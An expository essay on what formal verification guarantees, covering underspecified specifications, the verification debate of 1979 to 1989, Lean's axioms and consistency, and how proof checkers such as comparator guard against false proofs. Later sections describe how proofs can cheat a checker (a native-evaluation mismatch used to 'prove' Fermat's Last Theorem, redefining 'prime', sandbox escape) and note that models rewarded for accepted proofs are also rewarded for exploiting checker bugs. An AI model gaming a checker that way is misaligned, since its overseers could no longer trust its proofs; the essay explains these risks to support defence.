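# What formal verification guarantees when the specification itself is informal

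## What a proof of correctness claims

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, circuit or other designed system meets a precisely written requirement. It is about as old as the modern computer. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, dated Alan Turing's proof of a small program to 1948 and credited Robert Floyd with the general method, published in 1967. Floyd's method is to attach claims to chosen points in the program, then show that each stretch of code leads from one true claim to the next. Mathematicians now use related software to check theorems. People in both fields call a result "verified", and outsiders tend to take the word to mean more than a proof can support.

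Verification begins with an intention, which is what people want a program, theorem or system to be or do before anyone puts it into a formal language. For example, a shopkeeper may want the customer list in order. A specification is a statement in a formal language that the program has to satisfy, such as that no item in the output list is larger than the one after it. A program is the set of instructions a machine follows to produce that result, such as swapping neighbouring items that are out of order until no such pair remains. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) illustrates the difference between specification and program with a milk round. The specification requires one delivery at each store over the shortest total distance, and the program gives the directions, such as driving four blocks north, turning right and stopping at Gregory's Grocery Store.

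People write proofs inside a formal system, a language with fixed axioms and rules of inference. In a formal system for whole numbers, one axiom might be that adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged, and one rule might permit the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is software in which people write definitions, statements and proofs and have the computer check them. A user could write a formal statement (a mathematical claim in the system's language) that reversing a list twice gives back the original list, then build the proof step by step. A small part of the proof assistant, the kernel, checks the finished proof and accepts or rejects it. The kernel accepts the step to "B" that the rule above permits, but it rejects a step from "B" and "if A then B" to "A", even if A is true.

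### A sorting function

Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting function with a single requirement, that the output is in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. A proof assistant will accept a very short proof of this. The proof is correct, but the function is underspecified, meaning that some unwanted programs also satisfy the specification.

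It is easy to leave a requirement out of a specification. *The Specification Spectrum* (2026), an essay on programming with AI, recommends property-based testing, in which software generates thousands of random inputs and checks that a general property holds for each. Its sample test for a sorting function checks only that each item in the output is no larger than the next, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass. The essay also includes a test with a fixed answer, [1, 2, 3] for the input [1, 3, 2], which that program would fail.

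Experts can also miss what a specification leaves out. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the elements that two arrays share. It required every returned element to occur in both arrays and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong". An automated check then found that an empty list always satisfies the specification, because it doesn't require the output to include the shared elements. Changing an "if" to an "if and only if" fixed this.

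Adding a second requirement, that the output be a rearrangement of the input, fixes the sorting specification. Requiring only that the output "contains the same values" would allow a program to turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3], so the specification must require each value to occur as many times in the output as in the input. For lists of whole numbers, the two requirements together allow exactly one output for each input.

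These two requirements leave a lot unspecified. A program could meet them by trying every possible order of the items until it finds an ascending one. Twenty items have about 2.4 billion billion orders, so at a billion a second the search could take 77 years. The program could also fill the machine's memory with those orders before checking any of them. If a shopkeeper sorts customers by name and then by town, she probably expects the names within each town to stay alphabetical, but a specification that mentions only the town allows any order within it. The program could even send the customer list to a stranger while sorting and still meet both requirements. The programmer can add a requirement to rule out each of these problems, but only if she thinks of it.

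### Three questions

Someone who hears that a program or theorem is "verified" has three things to ask:

1. Does the statement follow from the axioms?
2. Does the statement express what people meant?
3. Does the thing that runs match the thing that the proof modelled?

A proof gives its strongest guarantee on whether the formal statement follows from the axioms. Lahiri compares three options: a test covers finitely many inputs, a runtime check covers the executions that actually occur, and a proof covers all possible inputs. A program that has sorted a thousand lists correctly could still fail on the next one. A proof that it sorts every list correctly rules out that failure, relative to the axioms and provided the proof checker's kernel has no error.

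A proof does not check whether the specification expresses what the programmer intended, but a test can sometimes reveal that it doesn't. Smith imagines a programmer who wants to factor a number C and specifies two outputs A and B with A × B = C. She writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but gets 1 and 14. She adds the requirement that neither output may be 1, and the next version can return −1 and −14. Both proofs are valid. She finds the fault because she already has an answer in mind when she runs the program. Tests generated mechanically from her specification would have missed it. Smith granted that attempting a proof often exposes such faults, since it forces people to state their assumptions.

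Testing has its clearest advantage in checking that the running system matches the model, because a test exercises the real compiler and chip along with the program. But a test covers only the circumstances that somebody arranges. Smith's example is the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland, which reported a large Soviet missile attack on 5 October 1960. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officers who assessed the report found it implausible, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time, and nobody fired. The designers' model did not include the moon, so a proof that the program met a specification written from that model would not have accounted for it. A simulation would also have passed, because engineers build simulations from the same model.

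### The dispute over program verification, 1979 to 1989

Computer scientists argued over these questions for a decade, often without saying which of the three they meant. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) began the debate with an argument mostly about proofs. They held that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues listen to the proof, retell it, generalise it and use it elsewhere. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. They argued that program verifications are so long and dull that nobody will read them, so no community will form to catch their errors. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines and the word "VERIFIED", and predicted that no verifier would ever return that word for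 a real-life program.

That prediction failed. Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, lists the core of an operating system, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack among the systems that people have since verified. Nobody needs to read those proofs line by line, because a small program checks them. People can instead give this checker the scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues wanted for each proof, because the checker stays the same from one proof to the next.

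De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's remarks about specifications have aged better than their other arguments. They pointed out that a program is formal but the requirement for it is informal, so the step from one to the other must itself be informal. They called this a fundamental logical objection but did not press it, because informality did not bother them. They added that proving a program agrees with its specification has value only if people derive the two independently, whereas in practice programmers revise each to fit the other. Real specifications are also far more complicated than the one for sorting. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates.

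The journal printed letters that November. Pomerantz and Glazer (1979), in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, sent congratulations. Richard Hill, who worked for a market-research firm in Lucerne, wrote that he could not recall a case in which a proof of correctness would have helped him, because the costly errors were in the specifications. He argued that neither testing (by which he meant testing against the specification) nor proving can detect those errors, since the program does meet its specification. Users find them quickly, by doing what Smith's programmer did with the number 14. Hill cited a survey of 69 data-processing departments that spent 48 percent of their staff hours on maintenance and enhancement, with only 17 percent of that share going to emergency fixes and routine debugging. These figures support his argument less than he suggested, because they combine needs that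 people had misstated with needs that had changed. Joshua Turner, of an insurance company in Philadelphia, made the logical point more sharply. He argued that a machine-readable specification is itself a kind of program, so a verifier can show only that two encodings agree, and both may miss what the customer wanted.

Leslie Lamport responded to De Millo and colleagues with a hostile *Letter to the Editor*, insisting that a theorem either follows from a set of axioms or does not. In a later note on the letter, he credited them with excellent observations but faulted them for offering a false choice between engineering that ignores verification and a view of verification held only by its most naive proponents.

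Smith argued in 1985 that a proof of correctness shows that two formal descriptions, the program and its specification, agree. He hardly questioned the reliability of the proofs themselves. A program, he argued, deals with the world through a model, a simplified picture that fixes what the program can take into account. Logic supplies a theory of how programs and specifications relate to the model, but nobody has a comparable theory of how the model relates to the world. When a program and its specification disagree, there is therefore no more reason to trust the specification than the program. Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call their agreement correctness and proposed "relative consistency" instead. He tried to specify a refrigerator to show how far a specification falls short of an intention. A specification that gave an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees,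 a limit on power and a price would admit a cool plastic bag, or a machine that hurls projectiles when someone opens the door. It would also rule out a good refrigerator that somebody has unplugged. Smith also asked whose intention counts. In his example, the people want peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defence, and several steps later a technician is writing code to tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one.

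The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) raised a different objection in *Program Verification*. He argued that deductive proof applies to algorithms because they are logical structures. In his view, programs running on machines cause physical events, which people can know about only from experience, so no proof can guarantee what a program will do. This objection concerns whether the machine matches its model, so it would hold even if every specification were perfect. Fetzer was criticizing the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who had written that people could in principle discover all the consequences of executing a program by purely deductive reasoning.

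Ten researchers replied to Fetzer's article in March 1989. In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues (1989) called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that their field had ever promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that they had to choose between absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, and relative verification, which applies to them but is inconclusive. Despite the insults, the two sides are not far apart, as the logician Jon Barwise (1989) saw in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, which gives what is probably the fairest settlement. He argued that a theorem about a program is a theorem about a mathematical model, as in all applied mathematics, and that models of computers are better than most. One of the replies he reports, from W. R. Bevier, M.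 K. Smith and W. D. Young, makes the same case about circuits, arguing that denying any useful relation between a physical logic gate and its mathematical function means denying that physical science is possible. Barwise was much less confident about the correctness of whole computer systems, which also depends on modelling the surroundings and the users, a task he described as much harder than modelling the computer.

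Thirty years later, Peter Ladkin (2019) pointed out in *Fetzer* that the philosopher's argument leaves out the specification against which a program is verified. Every program satisfies a specification logically equivalent to "true", even when it runs on a physical machine, and the proof is one step long. Such a specification is vacuous, meaning that it holds for a trivial reason. Verifying a program on a real machine is therefore at least possible, and the value of the verification depends on how much the specification requires.

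### Why AI makes the question pressing

For most of this history, proofs took so much work that few organisations could produce them, and so few had to ask whether their specifications were right. In 2009 seL4, the operating-system core that Kleppmann mentions, had 8,700 lines of C. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle, or about half a working day and 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

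Kleppmann argued in December 2025 that large language models are about to remove the cost of writing proofs. They are getting good at it, and their hallucinations do little harm because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can generate another. He would rather have a machine prove its code correct than have people review it. The hard part would then be writing the specification and knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people care about.

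Even an ordinary request can be read in more than one way. Lahiri gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader expects [1, 2, 3, 4] and another expects [1, 3, 4], with both 2s removed. An AI system can write a program for either reading, along with a matching specification and a valid proof, but only the user can say which reading was intended.

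People disagree about how hard the remaining work will be. Kleppmann thinks writing a specification is vastly easier than writing a proof. According to *The Specification Spectrum*, a full specification of a messy real-world application is often harder and longer to write than the application. Both may be right. seL4 has 23 lines of proof for each line of code, so a specification could be longer than the program and still much shorter than the proof. Kleppmann also expects AI systems to help draft specifications from ordinary language, and considers the risk of losing subtleties in translation manageable. That risk seems less manageable when one model drafts the specification, the program and the proof from the same interpretation of a request. The independence that De Millo and colleagues asked for is then lost, and an initial misreading will pass every later check.

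## Proofs are relative to axioms

A proof checker can establish that a statement follows from axioms, but not that the axioms are true. For a formal system T and a statement φ in its language, "T proves φ" means that there is a finite list of statements ending in φ, in which each statement is an axiom of T or follows from earlier ones by one of T's rules. This definition doesn't refer to truth, but logicians choose the rules so that true premises never lead to a false conclusion. So if T's axioms hold for the whole numbers, everything T proves does too.

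A proof guarantees its theorem only where the axioms it uses are true. For example, a system might have the axiom that a × b always equals b × a. This is true of whole numbers but not of matrices, the grids of numbers that engineers use to describe rotations. A theorem proved from this axiom may be false of matrices, even if the proof has no mistakes.

### Goodstein's theorem

The choice of axioms also determines what can be proved. Peano arithmetic is the standard first-order system for the whole numbers. It has axioms for zero, adding one, addition, multiplication, and induction (if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it). "First-order" means its variables stand for numbers, never for sets of numbers. ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice) is the usual foundation for ordinary mathematics and proves everything Peano arithmetic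 proves, and more.

A theorem that Reuben Goodstein published in 1944 separates the two. To build a Goodstein sequence, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. Change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. Then repeat the process with powers of 3, changing every 3 to a 4, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and reaches zero only after about 10^121,210,700 steps (Kirby and Paris, 1982, *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic*).

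Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches zero. His proof uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and eventually ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. At each step of the sequence, he replaces the base with ω.

| Base | Number written in that base | Value | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2² | 4 | ω^ω |
| 3 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | 26 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
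| 4 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | 41 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 2·5² + 2·5 | 60 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | 83 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

Changing the base doesn't affect the last column, because ω replaces whatever base is there. Subtracting 1 always makes the ordinal smaller. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the sequence has to stop, and it stops only at zero.

ZFC's axioms are strong enough for this argument, but Kirby and Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove the theorem. It can prove each case separately, since a long enough calculation settles what happens to 4, or to 266, but no proof from the Peano axioms covers every starting number at once. Kirby and Paris traced this to the length of the sequences, which grows faster than any function that Peano arithmetic can prove is defined for every input.

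The same limit applies to programs. Suppose a program takes a number, computes its Goodstein sequence and stops at zero. Given enough time and memory, it stops for every input. A verifier that used only Peano arithmetic could never prove this, but one that used set theory could prove it easily.

### Why a system can't vouch for itself

Someone who doubts a set of axioms might at least want a proof that they are consistent, meaning that they never prove both a statement and its negation. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, limits where such a proof can come from. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states it, a consistent system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The argument for a system T goes roughly like this:

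1. Give every formula and every proof in T a code number. A claim about proofs then becomes a claim about numbers, which T can express.
2. Use the codes to build a sentence G that is equivalent to "T does not prove G".
3. Suppose T did prove G. Checking a proof is a calculation, and T can do calculations, so T would also prove "T proves G". But G is equivalent to the opposite, so T would contradict itself. If T is consistent, then, it does not prove G.
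4. Step 3 is simple enough to write out inside T. So T proves "if T is consistent, then G". Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel’s theorems*, describes this as the essential part of the proof.
5. If T also proved "T is consistent", it would prove G, which step 3 rules out for a consistent T.

A stronger system can still prove that a weaker one is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen did this for Peano arithmetic in 1936, using induction along the same ordinals that appear in Goodstein's theorem. But anyone who doubts the weaker system has little reason to trust the stronger one. A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency.

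### What Lean assumes

Logicians therefore settle for proofs of relative consistency, which show that one system is consistent if another is. For Lean, the other system is set theory.

Lean's logic is a type theory, in which every object belongs to a type and a proof of a statement is an object whose type is that statement. Most of its rules are built in. Three more principles are axioms:

- **propext:** Two propositions that imply each other are equal, so a proof can replace either with the other anywhere.
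- **Quot.sound:** Mathematicians often make new objects by treating old ones as the same, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become a single fraction. This axiom states that when the chosen relation links two objects, they become equal in the new type.
- **Classical.choice:** If a type has at least one element, this axiom supplies one, even when nobody has a way of finding it. Lean's library derives from it the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false.

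In *Lean4Lean*, Mario Carneiro describes his earlier proof that Lean is consistent if, for every whole number n, ZFC plus n inaccessible cardinals is consistent. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by the ordinary operations of set theory. ZFC cannot prove that one exists. As *The Principles of Probability* (2025) explains, its existence would imply that ZFC is consistent, so ZFC would be proving its own consistency. Anyone who wants to use an inaccessible cardinal has to add its existence as an axiom.

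Lean's consistency proof uses inaccessible cardinals to account for Lean's universes. Each type belongs to a universe, and the universes form an infinite hierarchy. The proof translates types into sets and propositions into truth values, and an inaccessible cardinal provides a set large enough to serve as a universe. Any single Lean proof uses finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many inaccessible cardinals. A contradiction in Lean would therefore translate into a contradiction in set theory with finitely many inaccessible cardinals.

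Lean 4 has features that Carneiro's proof does not directly cover, although later work by Ullrich covers some of them. Carneiro also found an error in one of his technical lemmas. He reports that the consistency result still holds because it can be proved without the lemma, but he has downgraded some related theorems to conjectures.

Lean has a command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on, but it doesn't list Lean's built-in rules, which are assumptions too. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, used Lean to prove that excluded middle implies the consistency of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The command lists no axioms for this theorem, because excluded middle appears as a hypothesis inside it. Lean's rules plus excluded middle therefore prove that ZF is consistent, which ZF itself can't prove if it is consistent. Logicians had found it natural to expect a much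 weaker system. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 2,000 lines of Lean and proposed several of the main constructions. Carneiro reports that several earlier arguments in the project were wrong, and that a gap in one pen-and-paper proof was found only when it was formalised.

### Axioms that describe more than one thing

Like the sorting specification that an empty list satisfied, the Peano axioms are satisfied by structures that nobody had in mind. Add a new symbol c to Peano arithmetic, along with the axioms "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1", "c is greater than 2" and so on without end. A proof is finite, so a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these axioms. Any finite number of them hold if c is a large enough ordinary number, so the enlarged system is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. Gödel's completeness theorem, from his 1929 dissertation, then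 implies that some structure satisfies all of its axioms. This structure, called a nonstandard model, satisfies every Peano axiom but contains a "number" c that is larger than every ordinary number.

Kirby and Paris used a nonstandard model to show that the Peano axioms cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. The model satisfies the axioms but contains a number whose Goodstein sequence never reaches zero. If the axioms proved the theorem, it would hold in every model that satisfies them, including this one.

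A stronger language can exclude these models. If induction applies to every set of numbers, not only to properties that a formula can express, only the ordinary whole numbers satisfy the axioms. But this relies on "every set of numbers" meaning what people intend, and the first-order axioms of set theory have unintended models of their own. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, point out that a user can build, inside Lean, a structure that satisfies all the axioms of ZFC but in which the statement "ZFC is inconsistent" holds. That structure's whole numbers include a nonstandard one that codes a "proof" of a contradiction. Nobody could write this proof down, because its length is also a nonstandard number.

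Unintended models limit what people can prove, but they don't make a proved theorem false. In a Lean community discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2023), Jason Rute noted that a proof in ZFC is a proof for any model of set theory. That includes the intended model, provided that the axioms are true there.

Consistent axioms can still prove false statements about programs. Bresolin and Mamino give the example of ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". This system is consistent if ZFC is, because ZFC can't refute the new axiom. But it proves that a program searching for a contradiction in ZFC will eventually find one and stop. If ZFC is consistent, that program runs forever.

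Some theorems must be true if they can be proved in a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic. One example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If it were false, there would be a counterexample, which any system with basic arithmetic could confirm by calculation. A system that also proved the theorem would then contradict itself. The same reasoning applies to "no input makes this program return an unsorted list", since a bad run would be a finite calculation that anyone could repeat. It does not apply to the claim that a program always stops. It also does not apply to the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, because no finite calculation could refute it.

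This is why Bresolin and Mamino use the twin prime conjecture as their test case. They imagine a mathematician who accepts ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals and receives a Lean proof of the conjecture. Knowing that Lean is consistent would not be enough for her to believe the conjecture. They show that, under the usual translation, Lean and this set theory prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. She can therefore accept the proof. Their result does not extend to statements about all functions on the real numbers. Carneiro points out in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) that neither Lean nor ZFC can settle the continuum hypothesis, which is the claim that no set is larger than the whole numbers and smaller than the real numbers.

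### An extra axiom and a very short "proof"

Anyone can add an axiom in Lean. A proof of φ that uses an added axiom A proves only "if A, then φ". When a user writes "sorry" in place of a proof, Lean fills the gap with a placeholder axiom. Lean's editor shows a blue double check mark beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The mark appears even if the theorem relies on an earlier one that still contains a "sorry", so the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises users to print the axioms a theorem depends on and look for any beyond the standard three.

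A false axiom can destroy the guarantee completely by allowing the system to prove a contradiction. Suppose the system proves both A and not-A. From A, it follows that "A or Fermat's Last Theorem" is true. Since not-A rules out A, Fermat's Last Theorem follows. The same argument proves any other statement.

Native evaluation is a common way for an extra axiom to enter a Lean proof. Some proofs depend on a long calculation, such as a check that a large number is prime. Lean's kernel can do the calculation by working through the logical definitions, but this is slow. With native evaluation, Lean compiles the definitions into machine code, runs it, and adds the answer as an axiom. The proof then depends on the compiler. It also depends on every fast replacement that programmers have written for a logical definition, because nothing in the proof shows that the replacement agrees with the definition.

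*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, uses a mismatch between a function's compiled code and its logical definition to prove the theorem in Lean. The proof fits in a screenshot. The company's researchers were trying out a code-review method with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 when they found the fault, in a low-level Lean function that extracts part of a text. Their proof calls the function to extract one byte from a position far past the end of the text "a truly marvelous proof". By the logical definition, the result is empty, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the result was empty, while native evaluation added an axiom implying that it was not. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from that contradiction, without any of the number theory in Andrew Wiles's proof or in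 the 13 million lines of Lean that Anthropic had announced.

The trick was visible in the printed list of axioms, which included the standard three and a fourth whose name marked it as a product of native evaluation. Trail of Bits stress that this was not a soundness bug in the kernel, which had correctly derived a conclusion from a false axiom. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory-safety problem about three hours after the report, and fixed the disagreement between the two definitions five days after the report.

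Reading the list shows that a proof used native evaluation, but not whether the computed answer was right. Since version 4.29.0, Lean has added a separate axiom for each such computation, where earlier versions used one axiom for all of them. The Lean Language Reference describes native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside a few well-vetted tools, but warns that unrestricted use can produce invalid proofs. Independent checkers can't check these proofs because they have no access to Lean's compiler. Anyone who wants an independent check has to avoid native evaluation and accept the slower calculation.

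### How much doubt the axioms add

The standard axioms add very little practical doubt. Mathematicians have worked with ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, and one would affect ordinary mathematics as much as the machine-checked kind. Most results also need much less than Lean assumes. Kevin Buzzard, who is formalising Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, insisted in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that Wiles's proof did not use inaccessible cardinals. Buzzard's own proof will formally belong to a stronger system only because it is written in Lean. Carneiro has considered processing Lean proofs automatically to show that they do not need inaccessible cardinals, but this is apparently hard in practice because universes occur throughout the theory. A proof that a sorting function works needs little more than induction on lists, so it would probably still hold even if inaccessible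 cardinals turned out to be contradictory.

Added axioms deserve more suspicion, especially in proofs that an AI system wrote and nobody has read. But one command lists them, and a user can reject any proof that uses axioms beyond the standard three.

The Lean Language Reference lists five assumptions that remain after its strictest check, in which a tool named comparator rebuilds the proof in isolation and more than one checker can examine it. They are that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator works, that its isolation is secure, that the checkers don't all share a bug, and that nobody made a mistake in the theorem's statement. The logic is probably the safest of the five, because logicians have studied it for decades and it is the same for every theorem. The software changes from one release to the next, and Carneiro notes that developers introduced soundness bugs into the kernel when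 they extended it for Lean 4, though none had ever been found in Lean 3. The statement is different for every theorem, so somebody has to check each one.

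## How proof checkers accept proofs, and how false ones have passed

A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. The most serious are soundness bugs, which let the checker accept a proof of something false. Designers of proof assistants try to minimize the amount of code where a bug could have this effect. In 2026, people working with AI models still found soundness bugs in that code, and two false proofs each passed two checkers written by different programmers.

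### From source text to proof term

What a Lean user types looks very different from what the kernel checks. For example, to prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", the user writes the statement and then a proof, which may be a single command, called a tactic, that makes Lean search for one.

Lean then elaborates the text, turning it into complete expressions in a much simpler core language. Elaboration works out what each symbol refers to, fills in details that the user left out, and runs the tactics. It ends with a proof term, which for this theorem could be:

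`fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩`

This is a function that takes a proof h of "A and B" and returns a pair containing the right half of h followed by the left half.

The kernel works out what the term proves, regardless of how Lean found it. Since h proves "A and B", its right half proves B and its left half proves A. The pair therefore proves "B and A", and the whole function proves that "A and B" implies "B and A". This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If a faulty tactic had left the halves in their original order, the term would prove only that "A and B" implies "A and B", and the kernel would reject it because it doesn't match the statement.

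*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, describes its other jobs. The kernel has to decide whether two expressions are equal by calculation, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. It also has to check definitions of inductive types, which list the ways to build a type's members. A list, for example, is either empty or an item placed in front of another list. The kernel uses this definition to generate a rule for proving things about all lists by induction. If it generated a wrong rule, users could follow every rule and still prove false theorems. Several of the 2026 bugs involved inductive types.

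### Why the author of a proof term need not be trusted

A proof term is a certificate, meaning evidence that a machine can check without trusting whoever produced it. Anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 by multiplying, whether the factors came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a buggy program. Kleppmann's argument that AI hallucinations do little harm rests on this, and it also applies to buggy tactics, provided that the kernel catches the mistakes.

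This is why designers keep the kernel small. It is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a proof to establish its stated theorem but that the proof does not check. A few thousand lines of kernel code are much easier to examine than all the tactics, libraries and AI systems that might contribute to a proof.

A bare proof term can be checked without trusting whoever wrote it, but people usually receive a Lean file, which is also a program. Elaboration runs whatever code the file contains, in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference warns that this code can do anything on the user's computer, and that once an attacker has compromised the system, "no further meaningful checks are possible". Users may therefore have to trust whoever wrote the file.

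### The LCF approach

Isabelle and HOL Light use a design that Robin Milner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s for a proof assistant called LCF. In this design, a theorem is a protected kind of value in a programming language, usually a version of ML. The kernel provides a small set of functions that correspond to the rules of inference, and no other code can create a theorem. One function might take the theorems "A" and "if A then B" and return the theorem "B". However complicated a tactic is, it has to call these functions to produce a theorem.

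Isabelle checks each step while the proof runs and can then discard it, which saves a lot of space. Lean stores its proof terms, so a completely different program can check a Lean proof later, but the exported file for Mathlib, its main mathematical library, takes up 5.9 gigabytes. Without a similar record, someone who doubts an Isabelle theorem has to run the proof again in Isabelle, and trust both its kernel and the ML system that stops other code from creating theorems.

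In a mailing-list discussion about circular reasoning in Isabelle, Makarius Wenzel, one of its main developers, suggested ways to gain more confidence in the system. He wanted an independent checker for higher-order logic, the logic that HOL Light and the main version of Isabelle use. The developers of these systems would first have to agree on exactly what that logic is. He also wanted an independent implementation of the underlying programming language, and proposed a tool for exporting Isabelle proofs as a start. Lean already has an export tool and many outside checkers, so it is a better test of how much such checkers help.

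### Lean's ladder of checks

How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference calls a proof attempt honest if its author is trying to produce a valid proof, even if the code has bugs. It calls code malicious if it goes out of its way to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. Unreviewed AI-generated proofs fall in this second category. This makes sense even if the AI model has no intent to deceive, because developers who reward a model whenever Lean accepts its proof also reward it for finding bugs in Lean.

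The manual recommends four checks, each of which adds to the protection of the one before.

| Check | What it adds | What the user still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | Catches unfinished proofs of the theorem itself and honest bugs in tactics | The statement means what the user intended. The authors of imported libraries are honest, checked what their own theorems mean, and used no false axioms. |
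| List of axioms | Catches added axioms, and unfinished proofs in earlier theorems | The statement means what the user intended, and the library authors are honest. |
| Replay with lean4checker, which sends the stored proofs through the kernel again | Catches bugs in how Lean keeps track of accepted theorems, and code that adds theorems without a check | The statement means what the user intended. The library authors have not compromised the computer or changed how Lean interprets the statement. |
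| Comparator, with outside checkers | Catches actively malicious proofs, and bugs that affect only some of the checkers | The user's own copy of the statement is correct, and the isolated environment that runs the untrusted code is secure. |

The check marks are enough for everyday work among people who trust each other. But they also appeared on Trail of Bits's false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where the fault was outside the kernel. Replaying proofs with lean4checker would catch some simple cheats, and the manual recommends doing this automatically whenever a project changes. However, lean4checker does not validate the format of the stored files it reads, so an attacker could feed it corrupted ones.

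Comparator is for situations where someone has a strong reason to cheat. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, built it to support the AIMO competitions, where AI systems compete at mathematics. The manual also recommends it for "unaligned AI" and for marketplaces that pay for proofs.

### What comparator guarantees

The user writes a challenge file containing the theorem with a placeholder instead of a proof. The person or AI system claiming to have proved it supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the results in a simple format. It then checks that the two statements match, looks for forbidden axioms, and uses Lean's kernel to check the exported solution.

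To check that the statements match, comparator compares their text and every definition they use. Otherwise, a cheat could copy the twin prime conjecture word for word but redefine "prime" to mean "odd". The theorem would then be easy to prove, because infinitely many pairs of odd numbers differ by two.

Lean's *Comparator* documentation offers three guarantees for each theorem that passes:

1. The solution proves the same statement as the challenge.
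2. It uses no axioms beyond those that the user permitted.
3. The Lean kernel accepts it.

These guarantees depend on six assumptions:

1. The user controls or can trust everything that the challenge imports, directly or indirectly, along with the project's build settings.
2. The user has not already compiled the solution or any other potentially hostile file, since that could have altered the challenge.
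3. The user has installed the sandboxing and export programs where comparator can find them.
4. The sandbox works correctly, and the solution does not exploit a bug to escape from it.
5. The Lean kernel is correct. If the user also turns on an outside checker called nanoda, only one of the two has to be correct.
6. The user does not run comparator from a privileged account.

People can easily break the second assumption by accident, because they naturally open an interesting new proof in an editor, which compiles it. The fourth assumption covers a lot of software, because the sandbox depends on the operating system and the hardware. Lean's documentation includes an extra command to guard against a known vulnerability in the sandboxing program.

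Comparator can also accept a useless solution when a challenge asks for a definition as well as a proof. For example, a challenge might ask the solver to supply an answer, then prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when the answer does. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can define the answer as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. The proof uses only standard axioms, and the kernel correctly accepts it. Because the challenge was underspecified, Lean's developers advise that something other than Comparator, perhaps a person, should always check supplied definitions.

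### The soundness bugs of 2026

In March 2026, a search using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven soundness bugs in Rocq. Reports about Lean's kernel followed that summer.

Patrick Hulin found one of them, issue 14484, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's page on that release, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. But the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in more direct ways, so the bug gave attackers no new opportunity. It also did not affect comparator.

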